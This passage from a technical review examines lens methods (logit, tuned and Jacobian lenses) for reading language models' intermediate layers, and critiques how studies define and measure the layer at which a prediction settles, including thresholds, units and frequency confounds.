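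The objection applies more strongly to decoders more powerful than an affine map. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) studies Huginn, a model that runs the same layers repeatedly. The paper's "coda lens" decodes Huginn's intermediate vectors through the model's last two layers, so the reading includes the computation those layers do. The same is true of nostalgebraist's workaround for GPT-Neo.

The plain lens therefore tends to place settling too late, and the trained lens too early. In the simplest case, the model arrives at its answer somewhere between the two layers they indicate. Neither layer is a strict bound, because the plain lens can make a word it is biased towards look settled too soon, and the trained lens, as an affine map, will miss an answer that is present in a form it can't extract.

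### Lenses built on Jacobians

Gurnee and colleagues wanted a lens that would show "Mars" as well as "red", so they avoided training on the output. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here it records how much each coordinate of the final vector changes when one slightly nudges each coordinate of an intermediate vector. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, averages these matrices over 1,000 prompts, over positions $t$ in each prompt, and over the effects on that position and all later positions $t'$:

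$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]_{t' \ge t}, \qquad p_l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l J_l)\,W_U\big)$$

If $J_l$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens again. On the "Mars" prompt, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, offers an explanation. A map fitted to the output predicts where the model will end up when its vector contains, say, basketball, and that prediction includes whatever later layers usually derive from basketball. A tiny nudge doesn't set off that further processing, so its effect mostly reflects what is already in the vector.

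That can't be the full explanation. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that the average derivative equals the slope of the best-fitting straight line if the inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. For example, the function $x^3$ has the derivative $3x^2$, and if $x$ is a standard Gaussian, the average derivative and the fitted slope are both 3. If $x$ is always either −1 or 1, the average derivative is still 3, but the fitted slope is 1. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the vectors in transformers are far from Gaussian, so the two kinds of lens can differ. The J-lens also has no constant term, and it counts effects on later positions. According to the review, versions restricted to the current position outperformed the logit lens only mildly in Anthropic's tests.

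Ostrow and colleagues show mathematically that the averaging favours directions whose effects grow from layer to layer, last across many token positions and are similar in different contexts. The topic of a document fits this description, but the type of word due next does not, because it changes from one token to the next. The J-lens should therefore be poor at showing the next token, and the Anthropic comparison found that it was. The tuned lens matched the model's final distribution best at every depth, while the J-lens matched it worst, with a higher KL divergence than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a virtue, since they want to see intermediate concepts. But it makes the J-lens unsuitable for measuring settling depth, which depends on when a reading comes to match the final prediction.

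| Lens | Map applied before the output step | How researchers obtain the map | Likely error in settling depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | none | nothing to fit | too late |
| Tuned lens | matrix and constant | minimise KL from the final output | too early |
| Linear shortcut | matrix | minimise squared distance to a later vector | too early |
| J-lens | matrix | average derivatives | too late, mostly more so than the logit lens |

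The J-lens is also unreliable in early layers. In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the error of its linear approximation grows with distance from the output. A blog post, *J-Lens*, reports a failed replication on GPT-2. *R-Lens* changes how derivatives pass backwards through the network so that errors accumulate less, and reports clearer readings in early layers.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens makes a similar change. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes the method as also sorting each layer's vectors into eight clusters and averaging the derivatives within each, then weighting the clusters so that the lens brings out known intermediate steps. Petrowitsch and colleagues used it to look for hidden behaviours that fine-tuning had planted in a small Qwen model. When they used it to decode the changes in the weights, it ranked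 the telltale words higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings. All these refinements are designed to reveal concepts, so better results of this kind don't make them better measures of settling.

### How much the choice of lens changes a result

Switching lenses can have a large effect. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) decoded what individual components of a transformer write into the residual stream. In the middle layers, accuracy was 0.05 to 0.08 with the logit lens and 0.30 to 0.36 with a learned linear lens. With the learned lens, the components that complete "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst" became readable from layer 3, about six layers earlier than with the logit lens. One unit in layer 5 decoded to "opposite".

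A trained lens doesn't always help. *LatentLens* (2026) studies language models that receive images as extra vectors, and scores how interpretable the lens readings are at those positions. Across four combinations of language model and image encoder, the tuned lens beat the logit lens in one, by 1.8 percentage points, and did worse in the other three. In the combination where the logit lens worked best, the tuned lens scored higher in early layers but 31 to 44 points lower in layers 24 to 31. Part of the problem may be that the tuned lens is trained to match the model's next-token distribution, which need not describe the image at an image position.

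The choice of lens hardly matters for some measurements. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines whether open models can explain closed ones, replaced the logit lens with a tuned lens on 100 prompts with yes-or-no questions and found no sign of a significant effect on its results. The check was small and exploratory, with one training run and few layers. Comparing two possible answers is also less demanding than ranking a whole vocabulary, because a bias that affects both answers equally cancels out.

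Rankings of tokens depend more on the choice of lens. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) computed a per-token score called loudness from both the J-lens and the logit lens in two open models. The rank correlations between the two versions were only 0.32 to 0.60, so the loudest tokens differed between them. In the Qwen model, the logit-lens score was flat from layer 0 to layer 33, so its peak at layer 2 carried no information about depth.

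Studies of settling depth also depend on ranking, since they sort tokens or examples by how early they settle. Belrose and colleagues compared settling depth with how late in training Pythia 12B learned each example. The correlation was positive under the tuned lens on all eleven tasks they report, but negative under the logit lens on two of them.

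## Defining the layer at which a prediction settles

A lens gives a distribution for every layer, so researchers need a rule to get a single settling depth from them. The rule defines what has to match the model's final output, how closely, and whether the match has to last through the later layers. Researchers choose different rules, so two studies can report different settling depths for the same token even with the same model and lens.

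### What has to match

The simplest rule follows the top token. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, speak of a saturation event when an update moves the model's final prediction into first place and nothing displaces it afterwards. In their example, "dog" ranks third before an MLP sublayer runs, first after it, and first in every later reading. The settling depth under this rule is

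$$s_{\text{top}} = \min\{\,l : \arg\max p_j = \arg\max p_L \ \text{ for all } j \ge l\,\}$$

In 2,000 examples of Wikipedia text, Geva and colleagues found 1,184 saturation events caused by MLPs before the last layer in a 16-layer model and 1,579 in a 24-layer GPT-2.

The top-token rule leaves out the probabilities. After "My sister's name is", a model might finish with "Sarah" at 3.1% and "Emma" at 3.0%. If the two names swap places in the last layer, the prediction counts as settling there, although the distribution has hardly changed. A token can therefore settle late because the model is uncertain, even if the prediction took no extra work.

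A rank threshold tolerates such swaps. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, take the model's final top token $w$ and record the first layer at which it is among the top $k$:

$$s_{\text{rank}} = \min\{\,l : \mathrm{rank}_l(w) \le k\,\}$$

This still leaves out the probabilities and every token other than $w$. The same $k$ is also more selective in a larger vocabulary. The 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues used has a vocabulary of 267,744 words, about five times the size of GPT-2's, so a place in its top ten is about five times as selective.

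Other rules compare whole distributions. If $D_l$ is the divergence between layer $l$'s distribution and the final one, and $g$ is a threshold, then

$$s_{\text{div}} = \min\{\,l : D_l \le g\,\}$$

Chen and colleagues use JSD with $g = 0.5$. This rule doesn't depend on which token is most probable or which token the model outputs. In the earlier example, where an intermediate layer still gives "sofa" a higher probability than "mat", the JSD is only 0.154 bits, which is below $g$, so the prediction already counts as settled. Chen and colleagues also sampled each token from the GPT-OSS models' final distribution, so the token in the text may be one that had a low probability in the settled distribution.

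Lu, Fan and Xu (2026), in *HyperLens*, don't look for a settling layer at all. They add up how far the model's confidence falls short of certainty across the later layers:

$$\Omega = \sum_{k = i_0}^{L} (1 - C_k)$$

Here $C_k$ is the probability that the reading at layer $k$ gives to its own few most likely tokens, averaged over all the tokens of an answer. The starting layer $i_0$ comes from scanning backwards from the output until confidence stops falling. Confidence curves with different shapes can give the same area. For example, confidence of 0.5 for four layers gives the same area as 0 for two layers followed by 1 for two. $C_k$ measures confidence in whichever tokens layer $k$ favours, so a layer that is confident of the wrong word adds almost nothing. A prediction that stays uncertain to the end, like the sister's name, adds area at every layer without being difficult.

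### First crossing and lasting settling

The rank and divergence formulas above pick the first layer that meets the condition. A later layer may break it again. Lasting settling requires the condition to hold from the chosen layer onwards:

$$s_{\text{last}} = \min\{\,l : D_j \le g \ \text{ for all } j \ge l\,\}$$

Suppose a model has ten layers and one token's JSD from the final distribution, in bits, runs as follows.

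| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSD | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Lowest so far | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Highest from here on | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the rule that takes the first crossing gives layer 3, and the rule that requires the prediction to stay settled gives layer 8. Small changes in the threshold can remove this difference. At 0.4 both rules give layer 8, and at 0.7 both give layer 3.

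Chen and colleagues say that they enforce a "strict notion of settling". They replace each layer's JSD with the lowest value so far, and define the settling depth as the first layer where this running minimum is at or below the threshold:

$$\bar{D}_l = \min_{j \le l} D_j, \qquad c = \min\{\,l : \bar{D}_l \le g\,\}$$

But the running minimum first reaches the threshold at the same layer as the JSD, so $c$ is the layer of the first crossing with or without this extra step. In the table, both drop below 0.5 at layer 3, and the running minimum then stays at 0.45 while the JSD climbs back to 0.7. A strict version would use the highest JSD from each layer onwards, as in the table's bottom row.

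Chen and colleagues illustrate their method with a ten-layer model in which layers 8 to 10 count as deep. Their rule would not count the token in the table as deep-thinking, because its prediction came close once at layer 3, even though it then moved away for four layers. A rule based on lasting settling would count it. The first crossing can never come after lasting settling, so their rule misses some tokens that go through late revision but never includes one that lasting settling would exclude.

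*Darkness Visible* (2026) gives some idea of how often a token reaches first place and then loses it. It reports tuned-lens readings for 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer model, including the share for which the correct next token first reaches the top at each layer. These shares add up to 43.9% up to the second-to-last layer, but the correct token is on top at that layer for only 37.3%. About 15% of the tokens that had reached first place had therefore lost it by that layer.

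First crossing also makes common words appear to settle early. In Pythia-6.9B, Gupta and colleagues found that more than 75% of the tuned lens's top guesses at the first layer were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Almost 80% of those early guesses differed from the final prediction. When the final prediction is a common word such as "the", it can match the first-layer guess by chance. It then counts as settled at layer 1, even if the next layers predict something else.

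Lasting settling has the opposite weakness, because one stray reading near the output can push the settling layer almost to the end. Gupta and colleagues chose first crossing because they wanted to measure the minimum computation a token requires. They repeated the analysis with the last crossing and found the same broad patterns, so their comparisons between groups of tokens don't depend on this choice, though the exact layers may. Prediction depth, an older measure that applies simple classifiers to each layer instead of a lens, uses lasting agreement.

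### Agreement with the output, not with the truth

Except for the area under HyperLens, all of these rules compare each layer with the final layer. They require no answer key, and every prediction gets a settling depth because the final layer always matches itself. But the depth measures only when the reading came to agree with the output, so a model that settles on a wrong answer in layer 5 gets the same depth as one that settles on the right answer in layer 5.

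Comparing each layer with the model's output can reverse the natural description of what happened. In the earlier case of a model that suppresses the correct letter count, every rule based on the output treats the correct count as a prediction that has not settled yet, and places settling at the layer where the error takes over. *Darkness Visible* instead compares each layer with the correct token. This measures accuracy by layer, and it gives no depth to a token that the model never gets right.

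Because settling depth is defined by the final output, it also can't be computed until the model has run all its layers. This is a problem for early exit, which aims to skip some of them. Geva and colleagues therefore tried to predict saturation from the vectors that the MLPs were adding most strongly. In the 16-layer model, stopping when these vectors resembled earlier cases of saturation saved 3.2 layers on average, and the prediction at that point matched the final one 94% of the time.

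### Units and thresholds

JSD has a maximum of 1 only when it is measured in bits, using base-2 logarithms. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats and its maximum is ln 2, or about 0.693. A threshold of 0.5 is therefore 50% of the maximum in bits but 72% of the maximum in nats.

The choice between bits and nats can change the layer at which a prediction appears to settle. If the final layer is certain of "mat", an intermediate layer comes within 0.5 bits of that distribution once it gives "mat" a probability of about 29%, however it divides up the rest. To come within 0.5 nats, it needs only about 12%. In the ten-layer example, the rebound at layer 5 is 0.7 bits, or 0.485 nats. Someone who used nats and kept the threshold at 0.5 would conclude that the prediction settled for good at layer 3, not layer 8.

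A threshold of 0.75 makes sense only if JSD is measured in bits, because JSD in nats can never be that high and every token would settle at layer 1. Chen and colleagues tested thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 without stating the base of their logarithm. They presumably used bits, because they found differences between answers at 0.75, which would be impossible if every token settled at layer 1.

Chen and colleagues also tried KL divergence in place of JSD and kept the other settings the same, including the threshold of 0.5. On one mathematics contest, the switch turned a positive correlation between late settling and accuracy into a negative one. They attribute this to the numerical instability of KL, but the threshold may have contributed, because a KL divergence of 0.5 doesn't mark the same degree of closeness as a JSD of 0.5.

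### Models with different numbers of layers

A settling layer of 25 means something different in a 28-layer model and a 64-layer one. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, deal with this by dividing by the number of layers. Their threshold is relative too. They take the layer at which the KL divergence from the final output falls below half of its highest value in that model:

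$$s_{\text{half}} = \min\{\,l : \mathrm{KL}_l < \tfrac{1}{2}\max_j \mathrm{KL}_j\,\}$$

These are their results for three Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems. The layer numbers start at 0, so layer 25 is the 26th.

| Model | Layers | Settling layer | Share of depth | Layers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 28 | 25 | 0.93 | 2 |
| 14B | 48 | 41 | 0.88 | 6 |
| 32B | 64 | 58 | 0.92 | 5 |

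Predictions settle more than twice as late in the largest model as in the smallest when measured by layer number, but there is no trend when the settling layer is measured as a share of depth. The better measure depends on what the extra layers do. If a deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers, the share is the fair comparison. But if computing a sum takes ten sequential layers in any model, the prediction settles halfway through a 20-layer model and an eighth of the way through an 80-layer one, so the share makes the sum look easier for the deeper model even though the computation is the same.

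A threshold of half the maximum adapts to each model's scale, but it depends heavily on the single largest value. For a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the rule gave layer 20 on commonsense questions, layer 24 on contest mathematics and layer 1 on school mathematics. One extreme value could explain the layer 1 result, since it raises the threshold that the other layers have to fall below. Hu and colleagues also measured when the top five tokens at a layer began to overlap with the final top five by more than 0.3, which gave layer 23 for the same model and problems. They acknowledge that both lens measures are somewhat unstable.

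Chen and colleagues combine a fixed divergence threshold with a normalised depth. In a model with $L$ layers, they count a token as late if it settles at or after layer $\lceil \rho L \rceil$, with $\rho$ set to 0.85. The late band is the last six layers of a 36-layer model but only the last two of a 12-layer model, where a shift of one layer therefore matters far more. Lowering $\rho$ can only widen the band and add late tokens, although they describe the opposite effect. They warn that the share of late tokens might not be comparable between models.

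### Whether the top tokens settle in order

After the top token has settled, the later layers still change the rest of the ranking. Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, extended the saturation event to lower places. If $r_k(l)$ is the token in place $k$ at layer $l$, then place $k$ settles at

$$s_k = \min\{\,l : r_k(j) = r_k(L) \ \text{ for all } j \ge l\,\}$$

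In one example from the 48-layer GPT-2, "toy" settles in first place at layer 44, "ball" in second at layer 45 and "ribbon" in third at layer 46. Across 60,000 tokens of news text, the top five places also settled in order, from first to fifth, on average. An image classifier showed the same tendency, and so did a speech recogniser, though only for the first three places.

The tendency is weaker than the example suggests. For each token, Lioubashevski and colleagues compared every pair of places and computed

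$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs that settle in order and $D$ is the number that settle out of order or at the same layer. The average was 0.187 for GPT-2, which corresponds to about 59% of pairs settling in order. That is clearly more than in randomly shuffled sequences, but the neat succession of "toy", "ball" and "ribbon" is far from universal.

Lioubashevski and colleagues propose that the model performs a series of tasks, determining the top-ranked token, then the second-ranked, and so on. However, they also found some ordering in a GPT-2 with random weights ($\tau$ = 0.082), which has not learned any such tasks. Differences in margin would explain the ordering more simply. Among many random scores drawn from a bell curve, the gap between the highest and the second-highest is on average about twice the gap between the second and the third, and the gaps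 keep shrinking further down. Small changes from layer to layer therefore reshuffle the lower places more easily, so those places settle later. The selection of tokens also favours the reported order, because they kept only tokens for which the first place had settled within the first 85% of layers and set no such limit for the other places.

Two further experiments were meant to support the idea of a series of tasks. In the first, a simple classifier used a residual vector to identify which place was next to settle. It was right 91% of the time in the trained GPT-2, where guessing would give 20%, and 86% of the time in the untrained one, where guessing would give 33%. Most of what it detected therefore doesn't come from training.

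The second experiment copied vectors between positions. In one text, GPT-2 predicted "artist" after both "wanted" and "the", but the prediction settled at layer 25 in the first case and layer 40 in the second. When Lioubashevski and colleagues inserted the layer-25 vector from "wanted" at the next layer in the computation for "the", "artist" settled immediately. Over 200 such pairs, this happened often when the copied vector came from the settling layer or later, and almost never when it came from an earlier layer. The copied vector already decoded to "artist" and had kept doing so in its original position. The experiment therefore shows that a prediction's stability is largely preserved when its vector is copied. This doesn't require a separate switch, although the researchers compare the effect to flipping one.

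The layer at which the second-ranked token settles carries some useful information about whether that token is correct. When GPT-2's top-ranked token was wrong, the second-ranked token was correct 32% of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the output, and 17% of the time if it reached second place only in the last layer. The comparison didn't hold the second token's probability constant, so the tokens that settled early may simply have been more probable.

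Gupta and colleagues later built on these ideas by concentrating on the layers before the top token settles. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal did so by looking for one fixed layer, rather than a separate layer for each token, after which the whole ranking of a multiple-choice question's options remains stable.

Lioubashevski and colleagues used the logit lens and argue that the tuned lens could hide changes in the lower places of the ranking, because its training pulls every layer towards the final distribution. The logit lens avoids that problem, but its bias towards particular tokens can also change the ranking. The lower places are the most sensitive to this bias because the gaps between them are small.

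## Which examples and tokens settle early

Researchers linked settling depth to difficulty in image classifiers before they did so in language models. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) proposed that a network's answer settles in early layers for easy images and in later layers for hard ones. Later studies found a similar pattern in text, where common words such as "the" tend to settle first. This could mean common words are easy, or only that early layers predict them whatever the text.

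### Prediction depth in image networks

Baldock and colleagues studied networks that sort small images into classes such as "bird" and "airplane". They used a vote among similar images instead of a lens. At each layer, they found the 30 training images whose vectors were nearest to a given image's vector and took the most common label among them. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which every vote matches the network's final answer. If the votes at five successive layers are airplane, bird, airplane, bird, bird, and the network answers "bird", the prediction depth is the fourth layer. An image has a depth of zero if the vote based on its raw pixels and all later votes match the final answer.

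They applied the measure to three network designs and four datasets. For each combination they trained 250 models, each on a random 90% of the images, so each image was new to about 25 of the models. The models classified images with a shallow depth correctly more often and agreed more on their class. Nearly all models gave a shallow image the same class, and the lowest level of agreement at each depth fell linearly as depth increased. An image's depth in a single model also predicted how well 24 other models agreed on its class.

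The network also learned shallow images faster, meaning that its answers for them stopped changing at an earlier training step. Shallow images had larger margins too. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, average depth had a correlation of −0.70 with the gap between the two highest logits and −0.69 with the estimated size of the smallest change to the image that would flip the answer.

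These findings may all reflect how strongly a network favours its final answer. A network that strongly favours one class will tend to give the same answer in the next layer, at the next training step, after retraining and after a small change to the image.

A prediction that settles early can still be wrong. Baldock and colleagues found such cases by measuring each image's depth both when it was held out of the training set and when it was included. Images of birds flying against a blue sky were shallow when held out, and the models consistently misclassified them as airplanes. They were deep when included, because they had little in common with other birds. Images of ostriches were deep when held out and shallow when included, and Baldock and colleagues describe them as ambiguous unless the label is given.

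For the 100 most extreme images of the ostrich kind, the vote at layer 4 was right 98% of the time, while the full network was right 25% of the time. However, the way these images were chosen favours that result. A shallow depth in training usually means that an image's neighbours carry its true label from the early layers onwards, so the vote at layer 4 was likely to be right. Finding such images also requires knowing their labels.

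Baldock and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from deer, once in the standard way and once with a loss and an optimiser that don't reward large margins. With the second method, the average margin fell from 16 to 0.0002, and the votes became accurate only in the last layers. Accuracy also fell, from 87.6% to 69.5%, so the margin may not be the only cause. Since the images were the same both times, prediction depth depends on how the network was trained as well as on how hard the image is.

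### The training-step test on a language model

Baldock and colleagues expected their results to hold beyond images but left this for others to test. Belrose and colleagues tested it on Pythia 12B, whose developers released 143 copies saved at even intervals during training. They gave the model multiple-choice questions and used the tuned lens to find the layer after which its top answer stopped changing. They then compared this depth with the training step after which the saved copies consistently gave the same answer as the finished model.

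Questions that settled in later layers also tended to settle later in training. The rank correlation ranged from 0.156 to 0.660 across the eleven tasks, with a median of 0.530. The table gives seven of the tasks.

| Task | What the model has to judge | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PiQA | which of two everyday methods works | 0.660 | 0.620 | 76.1% |
| SST-2 | whether a film review is positive | 0.555 | 0.292 | 64.7% |
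| WinoGrande | whom or what a sentence refers to | 0.517 | 0.537 | 63.9% |
| LogiQA | the answer to a logic problem | 0.498 | 0.277 | 21.4% |
| QNLI | whether a sentence answers a question | 0.409 | −0.099 | 53.0% |
| RTE | whether one text implies another | 0.156 | 0.347 | 60.0% |
| QQP | whether two questions mean the same | 0.585 | −0.340 | 0.381 (F1 score) |

The tuned lens gave the higher correlation on eight tasks. The logit lens did better on WinoGrande and on RTE and MNLI, which both test whether one text implies another.

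The correlation's link to difficulty is less clear. The test counts a question as "learned" once the model's answer matches the one it gives at the end of training, right or wrong. On LogiQA, the model scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so most of the answers it "learned" were wrong, yet the correlation was still about 0.5. As with the images, a large final margin could make an answer stable both across layers and across training steps.

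A default answer could also produce the correlation. Suppose a model answers "yes" to most questions from early in training, and its early layers also favour "yes". Questions whose final answer is "yes" would then appear to be learned early and to settle early, even if they were no easier than the others. Comparing only questions with the same final answer and a similar margin would test this, but Belrose and colleagues report only correlations without these controls.

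The same problem would arise with tokens in ordinary text. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) found that language models learn frequent tokens substantially earlier in training than rare ones. If frequent tokens also settle in earlier layers, the training step at which a token is learned will correlate with the layer at which it settles, even if neither depends on how difficult a particular prediction is.

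### Early guesses favour common tokens

Gupta and colleagues studied which tokens the early layers tend to predict. They cut Wikipedia passages at random points, had four models (GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B) predict the next token, and used the tuned lens to read the top guess at each layer. They then sorted the guesses by how often each token occurs in Wikipedia. The ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of the text, and the tokens outside the top thousand make up 35 to 40%.

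The ten most frequent tokens make up most of the top guesses at Pythia-6.9B's first layer but a far smaller share of its final predictions. Tokens outside the thousand most frequent make up about 10% of the first-layer guesses and roughly 40% of the final predictions. The other models show a similar trend.

Across the models, later layers overturned about 60 to 80% of early guesses. In Pythia-6.9B, they replaced nearly all the first-layer guesses from outside the top thousand. Gupta and colleagues call this process "Guess-then-Refine". They suggest that in the early layers, attention has gathered little context and the facts stored in the middle layers aren't yet available, so the best guess is a token that is common everywhere.

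### Function words, content words and names

Gupta and colleagues sorted the models' predictions by part of speech, using 100,000 passages for each category, and recorded the first layer at which the final prediction ranked first. Determiners such as "the" and "a" reached that point at around layer 5 on average in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers. Prepositions and punctuation also settled early, while nouns, verbs and adjectives settled at around layer 20.

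They also counted how often each layer's top guess matched the final prediction. At layer 10, a match was almost twice as likely if the final prediction was a function word or a punctuation mark. They present this as an early-exit experiment, and it confirms that stopping early would preserve more of the function words. But it uses the same lens and final predictions as the main result, so it isn't independent evidence of why function words settle early.

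Another experiment tested facts whose answers are one, two or three tokens long, such as "New", "York" and "City" after "The Statue of Liberty is located in". In Pythia-6.9B, the first token of a three-token answer became the top prediction at around layer 27 on average, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. Gupta and colleagues conclude that choosing the direction of an answer takes the most computation and that the remaining tokens are easier to predict once the first is in place.

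This result is harder to attribute to common tokens, because "City" is not one of the ten words that early layers usually propose. But "City" is easy to guess after "New York", even without knowing anything about the Statue of Liberty. The averages for the first and second tokens also cover different sets of facts. For two-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first-token average comes from 353 prompts and the second-token average from 2,085. The study kept only correct predictions, and presumably many more second tokens were correct because the prompt already contained the first.

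Single-token answers settled earlier than the first tokens of longer answers. The layers were around 15 and 25 in Pythia-6.9B, and around 20 and 25 in Llama 3 8B. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model has to anticipate the rest of a longer answer. Token frequency could also explain the difference. Tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, keep common words whole and break up rarer ones, so single-token answers are likely to be more common names.

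When the models recalled a wrong fact, the gap between single-token and longer answers disappeared. Gupta and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 2.5, to decide where each wrong answer ended. In all four models, the second token of two-token answers still settled at an earlier layer than the first. The evidence that later tokens settle earlier is therefore stronger than the evidence that the first token of a longer answer settles late.

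### Two phases in multiple-choice answers

Gupta and colleagues also tracked how the possible answers to multiple-choice questions ranked across the layers. Each prompt began with four solved examples. The options were the letters A to D in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and "positive" and "negative" in the sentiment task. The valid options rose to the top of the ranking during roughly the first half of the layers, then stayed there while their order changed in the second half. Gupta and colleagues describe the first phase as collecting the options and the second as reasoning about them.

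They tested this division with activation patching, which replaces an internal vector with one from another run. They ran Pythia-6.9B on a sentiment question, took the vector at the last position after a given layer, and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering an MMLU question. When they patched an early layer, the model still answered with one of the letters, but when they patched a layer after the transition, it answered "positive" or "negative".

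The patching test doesn't use a lens, so it is good evidence that the set of options becomes fixed partway through the model. It doesn't show that the later layers reason, because the results would look the same if the model worked out the answer at earlier positions in the text and copied it to the last one. Finding the options may also involve little more than copying labels from the solved examples.

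The lens predicted the transition well in three of the four models. Gupta and colleagues placed it at the first layer where all the top-ranked tokens were valid options, which meant that A, B, C and D had to fill the first four places. This rule was too strict about the form of the answer for Llama 3 8B, where "neutral" was among the top guesses for sentiment questions and a lower-case letter sometimes took a place in MMLU. The rule therefore gave too late a layer, and the patching test showed that the model had already passed the transition by then.

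These tasks also had defaults. In the sentiment task, "positive" led on average until the last layer. If individual reviews follow the average, those the model ends up calling positive will settle early and those it calls negative will settle at the end, however obvious the sentiment is. In MMLU, the middle layers were biased towards option A, and the biases in GPT-2 XL were extreme.

### Easy tokens or default guesses

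Gupta and colleagues interpret their results as "Complexity-Driven Depth Use", meaning that easier predictions require fewer layers. But their finding about early predictions suggests another explanation. If early layers predict common tokens by default, a common final prediction will often match an early one by coincidence.

In an extreme case, a 32-layer model's lens reading would always be "the" up to layer 31, and the whole prediction would appear in layer 32. Every prediction of "the" would then settle at layer 1, and every other prediction at layer 32. If "the" accounts for 60% of determiners, determiners would settle at layer 13.4 on average and nouns at layer 32. Determiners would appear to need less than half the depth, although the model computed none of the prediction before the last layer. Gupta and colleagues repeated the analysis with the last crossing, which requires the match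 to last, but the same objection applies because "the" stays on top throughout when it is the final prediction.

Their figures for Pythia-6.9B give a rough idea of how much this matters. About 75% of first-layer guesses are among the ten most frequent tokens, and about 20% of those guesses match the final prediction. So at about 15% of positions, the first layer's guess is one of these ten tokens and matches the final prediction. These ten tokens make up about 33% of final predictions, so nearly half of those predictions already match at the first layer. This considerably lowers the average settling depth of determiners, prepositions and punctuation.

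The first layer must be using information from the text to produce some of these matches. "The" makes up only 4 to 5% of Wikipedia, so a lens that always guessed "the" would probably match the final prediction much less than 20% of the time. The current token may be enough, since "the" is a good guess after "of" but not after "the".

*Darkness Visible* provides some support for a separate group of very early matches. In the 12-layer model it studied, the correct next token ranked first at some layer for 47% of positions. In about a fifth of these cases, it first did so in the embedding or the first layer. Only about half as many cases were added over the next four layers combined, and most of the rest came later. The early group isn't limited to common words. "Lincoln" ranked first in the first layer after "Abraham", while the answer "second" in a prompt about the speed of light ranked first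 only in the last layer. Belrose and colleagues found that Pythia 12B's early layers also gave very confident predictions for the continuation of "It was the best of times", which the model had probably memorised.

So a default preference for common tokens can't fully explain early settling. "Lincoln" and the Dickens quotation settle early because the preceding words make them predictable. Such predictions are easy, and a small model could make many of them. But when an early layer's top token and the final prediction are both "the", the prediction may be easy in this way or the match may be a coincidence, and the settling layer is the same in both cases.

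Transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, and can stop at a different depth for each token, allow a comparison without the logit lens. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) found that spaces stopped earliest in both models it tested. On simple children's stories, numbers took the most repetitions. On educational web pages, words took the most (4.25 on average), compared with 4.16 for punctuation and 3.81 for numbers. The paper's explanation is that numbers in the stories often belong to simple sums, where more computation helps, whereas numbers on web pages are often rare and isolated, so more computation doesn't help. If that is right, a number can stop early because it is too hard to predict, rather than because it is easy.

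### Controls for frequency

Gupta and colleagues checked whether the guesses of common tokens came from the tuned lens rather than the model. They compared the average probability the lens gives each token with the average in the model's final layer, and found a close match. This match does not rule out the lens as the source, because a lens that always gave the model's average output would match perfectly, and its top guess would always be the most common token.

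Gupta and colleagues also retrained the lens, reducing the influence of "the" on the training loss by a factor of 1,000. "The" remained the second most frequent top guess in the early layers, so its high rank doesn't just reflect how often the lens saw it in training. This is better evidence that the preference comes from the model, although it covers only one word. Most of the logit lens's early guesses, by contrast, were tokens from outside the top thousand. They attribute this to the logit lens failing to decode early layers.

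Lens quality may also have affected the results of Gupta and colleagues, who used the tuned lenses released by Belrose's team. According to Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, the 2025 version of the tuned-lens paper calls these lenses severely undertrained and reports that a newer training method gets much closer to the model's output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) trained a Pythia lens with that method and found that its layer-by-layer results had correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 with those of the released lens. The order of layers therefore seems fairly reliable, but the exact settling layer could still differ despite the high correlation.

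Whether the lens is accurate is also a separate question from whether common words settle early because they are easy. If the early layers really do contain a preference for common tokens, the coincidence explanation becomes stronger. Three comparisons would help to separate it from ease:

- **Mismatched positions.** Compare each layer's guess with the final prediction from a randomly chosen other position. This gives the rate of matches to expect by coincidence.
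- **Equal frequency.** Compare easy and hard predictions among tokens that are about equally common and have similar final probabilities.
- **The same word.** Compare places where a small model also predicts "the" with places where only a large model does. If the harder cases settle later, frequency can't be the reason.

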